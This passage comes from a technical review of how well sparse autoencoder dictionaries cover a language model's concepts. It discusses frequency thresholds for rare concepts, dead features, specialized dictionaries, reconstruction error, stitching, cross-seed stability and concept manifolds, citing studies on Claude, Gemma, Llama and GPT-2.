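A test that allows one feature per concept would count New York City as missing, even though the two features together identify it. Representing cities by combinations of features isn't necessarily a defect, because a few features can distinguish many cities, as with the separate features for colors and shapes in the previous section. Some of the London boroughs that seem to be missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary might be represented this way.

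*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that weak firings of several other features might together represent a concept such as "deception". A person inspecting only each feature's strongest firings would not notice this. The post also mentions evidence against this possibility for code errors. When Anthropic switched off the feature for code errors, the model continued faulty code as if it contained no error, which suggests that this one feature represented most of the concept.

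Testing combinations of features makes chance matches far more likely, because a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs. Suppose a pair counts as firing only when both of its features fire. In the earlier example with 20 passages and random features, about 115 pairs would then match all 20 passages by chance.

One way to limit the search is to use only the features that are active on every training example of a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this, then looks at which other examples activate all of those features. For New York City, this method would select the two features above. If every mention of Buffalo also activated both, the dictionary would not have separated the two cities.

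The usual reply to this defense of SAEs is that a dictionary fails as an explanation if it needs many features for each concept. With enough features, a classifier can recover almost anything in the activations, because the features together nearly reconstruct them. *AlignSAE* (2025) measures how many features each concept takes by averaging every feature's strength over the concept's examples, converting the averages to shares and calculating their perplexity. In an ordinary SAE, each concept took hundreds to thousands of features.

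That figure probably overstates how scattered the concepts are. Every example also contains grammar, other words and a general subject, and the features for those raise the count even if a single feature represents the concept. A fairer measure is how many features a probe must use before its accuracy approaches that of a probe on the raw activations. The neutrino study uses sparse probes in this way.

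Besides the number of features, it matters whether each one makes sense by itself. The two New York features do, and they would be just as useful for identifying Chicago or Albany. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs often spread word order, which has only two possible values, over ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with no clear meaning. A probe could combine these features into an accurate detector, but a person reading them would learn nothing about word order.

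There is also some evidence that features don't combine as neatly as the New York example suggests. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found that the resulting changes in the set of active features did not match the changes in meaning that a person would see. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary, but the result is a reason to verify each combination on held-out text before counting it as coverage. Reporting coverage separately for single features and for small groups would let readers judge how much of it depends on combinations. Choi and colleagues do something similar for the 113 datasets, reporting scores for the best feature and for the best five.

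### Concepts nobody listed

A perfect score shows only that the dictionary covers the concepts on the list. The researchers who studied chess chose their strategic concepts from their own knowledge of the game and earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. If the model tracks some pattern that chess players have no name for, the test can't show whether the dictionary contains it.

Testing against a list also examines only a tiny part of a large dictionary. With five features per task, SAEBench's 35 tasks can involve at most 175 features, or 0.3% of a dictionary with 65,536. The 113 datasets can involve at most 565, or 0.9%. The remaining features may represent important concepts or nothing.

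Researchers cannot treat the score as an estimate for all of a model's concepts, because the list is not a random sample of them. People choose concepts that they can name and that have labels available, and these tend to be common and simple. A dictionary that covers 90% of such a list could cover a much smaller share of everything the model represents. Adding more concepts of the same kind would make the 90% figure more precise but not more representative.

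## Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Test lists mostly contain common concepts, which dictionaries cover most easily. Templeton and colleagues used their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet to study how coverage falls as concepts get rarer. The main quantitative rule for how large a dictionary needs to be comes from their results.

### The completeness study

To find out whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they used this procedure:

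1. Give the model a prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features fire on the last token.
2. Take the five features that fire most strongly.
3. Have Claude write an explanation of what each one responds to.
4. Ask a person whether any of the explanations specifically gives the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

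An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that mentioned such physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just barely pass.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The smaller dictionaries generally covered fewer concepts.

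This procedure needs no labeled text, but it doesn't measure how many mentions of the concept a feature misses. In July 2024, Anthropic tried to measure this for four features by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept. Those snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its feature.

### The frequency rule

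Templeton and colleagues then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings, ranging from common to very rare, and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. The frequency above which concepts tended to have a feature was similar in all four categories.

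In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below 1/A, where A is the number of live features. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features made the three coverage curves roughly coincide. The curve rises gradually, so some concepts above the threshold lack a feature and some below it have one.

The largest dictionary has 34 million features, but 65% of them are dead. About 12 million are live, so its threshold is about one mention per 12 million tokens. Calculating the threshold from all 34 million features would make it nearly three times too low. Because of the dead features, the largest dictionary reaches concepts only about 11 times as rare as the smallest one does, despite having 32 times as many features.

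Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law. If concept frequencies follow that law and SAEs learn concepts from most to least common, a dictionary with ten times as many live features should have features for concepts ten times as rare.

By this rule, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The total number of features needed is the live number divided by the share that survive:

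total features = A / (1 − dead share)

| Dead share | Total features for 1 billion live ones |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 billion |
| 35% | 1.54 billion |
| 65% | 2.86 billion |
| 90% | 10 billion |

The dead share in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries rose with size, so the lower rows may be more realistic unless training improves.

Such a dictionary would also need far more training text. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is a factor of 83, so if the same share of features were dead, training would take about 6,900 times as much compute.

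Even a billion features might not be enough. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, noted that the largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He assumed at least a hundred such places per neighborhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter and suggested that they might be the vast majority of a model's features, although each matters less because it is uncommon. Without much more efficient methods, researchers may never find features below some frequency.

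### How the dead count affects the rule

The rule depends on the number of live features, but a count of live features misses some of the rare ones. The effect is easy to calculate, although Templeton and colleagues don't do so. A feature that fires once per 12 million tokens is expected to fire 0.83 times in their 10-million-token sample. By the sampling formula for dead features, its chance of never firing there is

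e^(−10/12) ≈ 43%

Nearly half of the features at the largest dictionary's threshold would therefore count as dead. The true number of live features may be higher than 12 million, and if so, the measured threshold might not be below 1/A. The smallest dictionary doesn't have this problem, because features at its threshold fire about ten times in the sample.

A sample must contain about three tokens per live feature to catch 95% of the features at the threshold. That is 36 million tokens for the largest Claude dictionary and 3 billion for one with a billion live features.

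### What the frequencies measure

The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side. This misses names followed by a comma and descriptions that don't use the name. It also counts the verb "lead" as the metal. If the search misses half of a concept's occurrences, a concept measured at one in 12 million tokens occurs once in 6 million. These errors affect the threshold's level more than how it changes with dictionary size, because the same counts apply to all three dictionaries.

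A feature can also fire more often than the name of its concept appears. Many of the country features in these dictionaries fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name, so they are less likely to look dead than the 43% figure suggests.

A harder problem is that the SAEs' training text was very similar to Claude's own, so a rare element might lack a feature either because the SAE saw too few examples of it or because Claude never learned a clear representation of it. Templeton and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributes. Training the SAE on more suitable text would help only in the first case.

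One way to separate the two is to keep the language model fixed and train SAEs on different text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on LessWrong, did this with a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is involved in declining harmful requests. The report found that SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, and their most relevant feature was too coarse to steer the model as well as the direction itself. SAEs trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had more useful refusal features. Because the language model was the same, its representation of refusal can't explain the difference.

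This concern also applies to the Claude dictionaries, because Templeton and colleagues trained them on text that contained no conversations in Claude's chat format. A concept that comes up mainly in such conversations could be common when people use the model but very rare in the dictionary's training text.

### Dictionaries for one subject

If the dictionary size needed to capture a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's own training text, a dictionary for one subject can be much smaller. Suppose a disease comes up once per 50 million tokens of web text but once per 50,000 tokens of medical text. By the frequency rule, a general dictionary would need about 50 million live features to have an even chance of having a feature for the disease, and a medical one would need about 50,000.

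In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a small sample of text on a subject, retrieved similar documents from a large corpus, and continued training a general SAE on them. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. Retrieving documents by similar meaning worked better than keyword search, especially when they tested the SAE on a different style of physics text.

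To measure coverage, one study checked whether each token in a set of physics papers was among the ten next tokens that at least one feature promotes most strongly. The specialized sparse autoencoder (SAE) covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general text. This is indirect evidence, because a feature that promotes a physics term doesn't necessarily detect the concept behind it.

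They also tested whether specialized features helped to remove gender bias from a classifier. The classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. The researchers switched off features associated with gender, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. These are the accuracies for the group with the worst result:

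| Dictionary | After removing features | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 features | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 features | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 features | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With 4,096 features, the specialized dictionary did slightly better than a general one with eight times as many. But the general dictionary of the same size was a weak baseline, because the researchers made it by keeping the first 4,096 features of the large one. Retraining the classifier also nearly eliminated the specialized dictionary's advantage when both dictionaries were full-sized. Because gender is a common concept, the experiment is stronger evidence that specialization saves space than that specialization finds rare concepts.

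Specialized training still favors the most common concepts within the subject. To counter this, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with a "tilted" loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

tilted loss = (1/t) ln(average of e^(t × loss))

Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.09, but the tilted loss is 5.4 at t = 1 and 9.5 at t = 10, so training concentrates on the high-loss example. In tests, tilting improved the coverage of rare tokens and produced features that fired more broadly. It also made the features less precise for controlling the model, and high values of t can make training unstable. Tokens with massive activations could also dominate the loss without representing any rare concept.

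O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained medical SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same L0, their SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, which were trained on general text. Their example features include ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while several of their Gemma Scope examples respond to words such as "often" and "get". These examples were selected, and explained variance on medical text doesn't measure how many diseases have a feature.

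The drawback of continuing to train a general dictionary on one subject is that it can forget the others. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the general SAE and training a second one, with only 1,024 features, to reconstruct its errors on the new subject. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two. These are the shares of variance explained on Qwen-2.5-7B:

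| Text | General SAE | With the added features |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| General web text | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |

Continuing to train the whole SAE on the debates raised its score there to 85.0% but lowered its score on general text to 51.5%. Targeting errors may not be essential, since adding 1,024 randomly initialized features to the original SAE and training only those also reached 77.4% on the debates, with slightly more features firing per token.

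Muhamed and colleagues suggest that specialized dictionaries could help detect rare safety-relevant behavior, such as deception, by flagging text that strongly activates a relevant feature. They tested their method on toxic text but not on deception. The method also depends on good initial examples, so it can find unexpected concepts within a chosen subject but can't identify which subjects to search.

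### Concepts that form continuous families

The extra features in a larger dictionary may represent finer distinctions within common concepts instead of the rarer concepts that the frequency rule assumes. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, a San Francisco feature in the smallest split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

This could go much further with concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colors and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces, with similar values close together. An SAE may approximate such a shape slightly better with each added feature.

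Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing up a budget. Suppose concept i has frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ features, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss when it is present. The SAE then minimizes

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where the numbers of features must add up to the size of the dictionary. For an ordinary yes-or-no concept, the first feature removes most of the loss and a second adds nothing. The best allocation gives one feature to each concept in order of frequency, which agrees with Templeton and colleagues' results.

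For a continuous family represented by n features, the loss may fall slowly, in proportion to n^(−β). Suppose a family is present on 10% of tokens and β is 0.05. After 10,000 features, adding one more lowers the total loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000^(−1.05), or 3 × 10^(−7). Adding a feature for a yes-or-no concept with frequency p lowers it by about p, ignoring the sparsity penalty. The SAE therefore lowers its loss more by adding a 10,001st feature for the family than by adding a first feature for any concept that occurs less than about once in 3 million tokens.

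How much this matters depends on how quickly concepts get rarer. Suppose the frequency of the r-th most common concept is proportional to r^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows more slowly than the dictionary, in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) for N features. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was a continuous family and all the others were yes-or-no concepts. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all its features went to the one family. Those features could all be active, so a utilization score could be perfect.

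Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Their strongest evidence against it comes from SAEs trained on artificial families. When every point was the same distance from zero, the SAEs could use at least 10,000 features on some families. In the case the researchers consider more realistic, the distance varied, as it would if a concept could be present more or less strongly, and the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension. The researchers also found few features with nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope. If thousands of features were crowded onto one simple family, there should have been many.

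The evidence on α is weaker. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which the paper infers an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in the paper's formula the exponent is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and the troubling case less likely. Firing frequencies are also an unreliable guide to how often the underlying concepts occur, because splitting and absorption distort them.

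Templeton and colleagues' rule can't settle the question either. In this model, the threshold frequency falls as N^(−(1+min(α, β))). A threshold close to 1/A therefore fits either a Zipfian distribution of concepts, with α near zero, or a dictionary that uses most of its features for continuous families, with β near zero.

Bhalla and colleagues provide some evidence that real SAEs use more features than necessary. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and checked how many features it took to reconstruct each family. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the family occupies, because the SAEs had spread it over many partly redundant features. The number of features was still far below the 97 million that one family took up in the simulation.

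Their results also make it harder to say which concepts are missing. Most of the SAEs had features that responded to the last digit of a year, each firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 might therefore have no feature of its own but still be identified by two broader ones, as with New York City in the earlier example.

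## Looking for gaps without a list of concepts

Every coverage test so far starts from a named concept. To find missing content that nobody has listed, researchers can examine what the dictionary fails to reconstruct and how it differs from other dictionaries. They can also ask whether single features are the right way to represent the concepts.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error x − x̂ is the part of an activation x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When the dictionary is missing a direction, the error it leaves is linearly predictable from the activation. For example, if activations have the form (a, b) and the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0), the error is always (0, b), which a fixed linear map can compute from the activation.

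In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for such errors in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the best linear map from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and they put the overall figure at about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict; a linear formula accounted for 70–95% of its variation.

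An SAE's error can be linearly predictable from the activation even if no concept is missing. For example, if the SAE made every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but this shrinkage explains only part of the result. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

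In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that the linear map can't predict stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0, across dictionaries whose sizes varied by orders of magnitude. Only the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as we would expect if it contains the features that larger dictionaries learn. If the trend continues, no increase in size will remove the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with size, though the researchers had too few SAEs there to be sure.

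To find out whether the two parts differ in content, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and explanations of its features were about 5 percentage points more accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the linear part is at best a rough measure of missing features. A better method of choosing features for each activation reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so choosing features poorly doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear part.

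Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A small SAE's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger SAE's error well. A researcher can therefore use a small SAE to find text that a larger one will probably reconstruct badly, then read that text for clues to what is missing.

### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

Two errors of the same length can have very different effects on the language model. To measure the effect, researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the model finish its computation, and see how much its next-token loss rises. They often convert the result to a percentage, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does:

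loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's ordinary loss, L_replaced is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L_removed is the loss when the average activation replaces every activation. A score of 1 means the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged.

A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on a model's loss. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, and the sign of the second determines whether the model continues in French or English. An SAE that reproduces the first coordinate exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance. But the model must then split its probability equally between the two languages, which raises its loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, on every token.

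Loss recovered can make this failure look minor too. If the original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 2.69, and the loss without the activations is 12, the SAE scores (12 − 2.69)/(12 − 2), or 93%. The denominator is large because removing a layer's activations leaves the model barely able to predict text, so a serious loss of ability lowers the score by only a few points. The score also depends on how researchers remove the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report that a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features recovered 91.5% of the loss when they compared it with setting the activations to zero, but 87.6% when they compared it with replacing them with their average. The rise in loss is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on this choice.

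Massive activations provide a real example of the gap between reconstruction and behavior. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterward, the rise in loss fell by up to 44%, depending on the model. Explained variance would hardly reflect this improvement, because the dominant direction accounts for nearly all the variation.

There is also a broader mismatch between reconstruction error and behavioral error. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, testing how well the effects of features explained the model's behavior when several features were combined. Across three tasks, the rank correlations between reconstruction error and two measures of behavioral error were all between −0.12 and 0.03.

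Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up studies, this difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared with changes that pointed from one real activation toward another. SAE errors thus seem to affect the model about as much as ordinary differences between activations do.

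Substitution is poor at detecting rare gaps because the loss is an average over tokens. If a missing concept occurs on one token in a million and its absence adds 5 to the loss there, the average rises by only 0.000005. Looking at the tokens with the largest loss increases would work better.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary can reveal what a smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues add a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one and check whether reconstruction improves, a method they call stitching.

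Suppose the smaller dictionary contains only (1, 0) and reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0), for a squared error of 16. Adding a feature along (0, 1) with a strength of 4 removes the error, so that feature captures something the smaller dictionary missed. Adding a near-copy of (1, 0) with a strength of 3 counts the same content twice, so the reconstruction becomes about (6, 0) and the squared error rises to about 25. Such a feature can be useful only if it replaces its counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

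Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers use a shortcut. They call a feature novel if its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7, and a reconstruction feature otherwise. For Gemma Scope they lowered the cutoff to 0.4. They then turn one dictionary into the other in two stages:

1. Add the novel features one at a time, which raises L0.
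2. Link the remaining features to similar ones in the smaller dictionary, and swap each linked group for its counterpart, which usually lowers L0.

Both stages reduced the error on average as the dictionary size doubled repeatedly from 768 to 12,288 features. Larger dictionaries therefore add missing content as well as splitting existing features.

When they compared the two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one (43%) were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The researchers then measured reconstruction error with and without this feature firing:

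| Dictionary | Error when "make sure" is inactive | Error when it is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 features | 2.70 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
| 1,536 features | 2.23 | 2.52 | 0.29 |

Both dictionaries do worse on this text, but the one without the feature worsens by twice as much. The novel features as a group showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence of a gap, and nobody had to think of "make sure" in advance to find it.

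Under the cosine cutoff, a feature that only combines existing features can count as novel. If a feature is an equal mix of three perpendicular features that the smaller dictionary already has, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58, so it passes as new. Leask and colleagues found many such mixtures by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts related to science, fame and Germany, among others. The second SAE had 2,304 elements and explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using an average of four elements per feature. Given only explanations of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

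Stitching can find only gaps that the larger dictionary has filled. Loss recovered was still improving slightly at 98,304 features, the largest GPT-2 dictionary in the study, so even that dictionary probably wasn't complete.

### Comparing training runs

Comparing two dictionaries of the same size can also reveal features that one has and the other lacks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

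By this rule, two runs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Wider dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. At that rate, the nine runs together would contain about 103,000 such features. If each represented a separate concept, any single run would be missing about 92,000 concepts that appeared in the others.

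Some unshared features seem meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the feature fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.10. Features found in more runs were easier to explain on average, but many found in only one run still scored well.

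### Gaps or different descriptions?

Two dictionaries can have no features in common even if neither is missing any information. For example, three directions 120° apart can reconstruct any point in a plane, using at most two at a time. Rotating all three by 60° gives a second set that works equally well. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so a comparison across seeds would find no shared features.

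Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that much of the disagreement between runs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature in one run had a close match in the others, comparing only decoder directions. The average was about 75%. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

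Removing stable features damaged both reconstruction and next-token loss much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Delisle and Tan's tiles, described earlier, are an important exception to the finding that unstable features have less effect, because they rarely recur but have large effects when removed. Across all features in their SAEs, importance and reproducibility were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

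Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the spaces that the unstable features span in different runs. The main directions of one run's space accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as for the first run's own. This suggests that the runs divide up the same space in different ways. But the effective number of dimensions of that space was 59–65% of the total, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Two spaces that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the result is weaker evidence of a shared space than it would be if the spaces had only a few dimensions.

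A synthetic experiment shows that the mechanism can work. It used activations built from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs tended to find the plane itself. This is still a coverage failure, because the dictionary preserves information about those 20 concepts but doesn't give each one a feature.

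Disagreement can also come from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference by 25 million tokens, but the features were not. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose:

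| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, however low the similarity, so it can be a weak sign of a match. Even at a moderate average similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, one feature for medical terms had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

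The study varies the amount of data, so it can't show how much dictionaries trained from different seeds would differ. In two of its three printed examples, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same initial weights, which would make their features easier to match.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will converge on the same features if they have the same objective, the data is sufficient, training approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of its features. More data can't make a solution unique. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the unstable share fell early in training but leveled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, which suggests that insufficient data isn't the whole explanation.

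Slow optimization may partly explain why SAEs trained with different seeds differ. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. An SAE stuck in a poor local optimum could have real gaps in its dictionary.

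The check Leask and colleagues used for "make sure" could help distinguish these cases. If the first run reconstructs text unusually badly wherever an unmatched feature from the second run fires, the first run is probably missing something. If its error there is no higher than the second run's, it probably represents the same content with other features. Without such a check, neither the 30% nor the 42% figure can be read as a coverage score.

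Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is complete, either. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, runs of a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 agreed closely, with almost no unstable features, but the SAE explained only 83% of the variance. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 64 had 10% unstable features and explained 89%.

Two runs can learn identical dictionaries but activate different features on the same input. In the first section's example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) could reconstruct (3, 4) with either the first two features or the third alone. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when every run learns the same directions. They therefore compare both the directions that two runs learn and the feature strengths that the runs assign to the same activations. A concept could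 have a matching feature in one run but not in the other, even with identical decoders.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

A feature is a single direction, so it is a poor fit for the curves and surfaces described in the previous section. Researchers call these shapes manifolds, and the one for the days of the week is a loop. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses this loop by moving activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next. The model's predictions changed smoothly along the way, which indicates that it uses the loop.

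An SAE can represent such a loop in several ways. Suppose the seven days are equally common and are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 centered on (2, 2).

- *Capture* uses a small, fixed group of features for the whole shape. Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both fire on every day, at strengths between 1 and 3 that serve as coordinates.
- *Shattering* gives each part of the loop its own feature, such as one for each day.
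- *Dilution* spreads the loop over many overlapping features, such as seven that each fire on three neighboring days.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each feature covers only part of the shape. The choice determines how the dictionary scores on a list of concepts:

| Representation | Best F1 for "Tuesday" | Best F1 for "day of the week" |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.25 | 1.00 |
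| Shattering | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Dilution | 0.50 | 0.60 |

All three preserve which day it is. But at a threshold of 0.7, capture misses every individual day, shattering misses the general concept, and dilution misses both. Even the shattered dictionary, with a perfect feature for each day, has no feature for their order.

Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mostly dilute these shapes. For the days of the week, individual features favored particular days, but the boundaries between them depended on the type of SAE. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when k was about 4. With a higher k, many redundant features fired at each point. Sparsity settings may therefore affect whether a concept looks missing.

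Tiling would also help explain why runs with different seeds learn different features. Two runs can divide the same loop at different places, as in the example of the rotated directions, and both can be valid. Bhalla and colleagues make this argument but don't measure how much of the difference between real runs tiling explains.

If a concept is spread over several features, researchers have to find the group. Similar directions are a poor guide, because the features that span a shape may be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features fire together or avoid each other, using an Ising model, a tool from physics. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i fires on a token and −1 if it doesn't, then fit

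probability of a firing pattern ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the others. Features that jointly capture a shape tend to have positive links. Features that shatter it have negative links, because a token about Tuesday activates the Tuesday feature and not the Wednesday one. Strong links of either sign can therefore mark a group.

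On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias without labels. It also found a group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, a concept nobody had listed. Testing for a single matching feature could have led researchers to wrongly count that concept as missing from the dictionary. The researchers still consider the method an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the links between groups less clear.

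## Do the scores track true recovery? Synthetic data and random baselines

A score for a dictionary is useful only if it tends to improve as the dictionary gets closer to the features the language model uses. Nobody knows what those features are, so researchers test the scores indirectly. Some build synthetic activations from features they choose and check whether an SAE finds them. Others make part of an SAE random and check whether its scores fall.

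### Scoring an SAE against known features

To make synthetic data, researchers give each true feature a random direction and a firing frequency. For each activation, they decide at random which true features are present, multiply each one's direction by a random strength, and add up the results. The SAE trains only on these sums. Afterward, the researchers can compare its features with the true ones:

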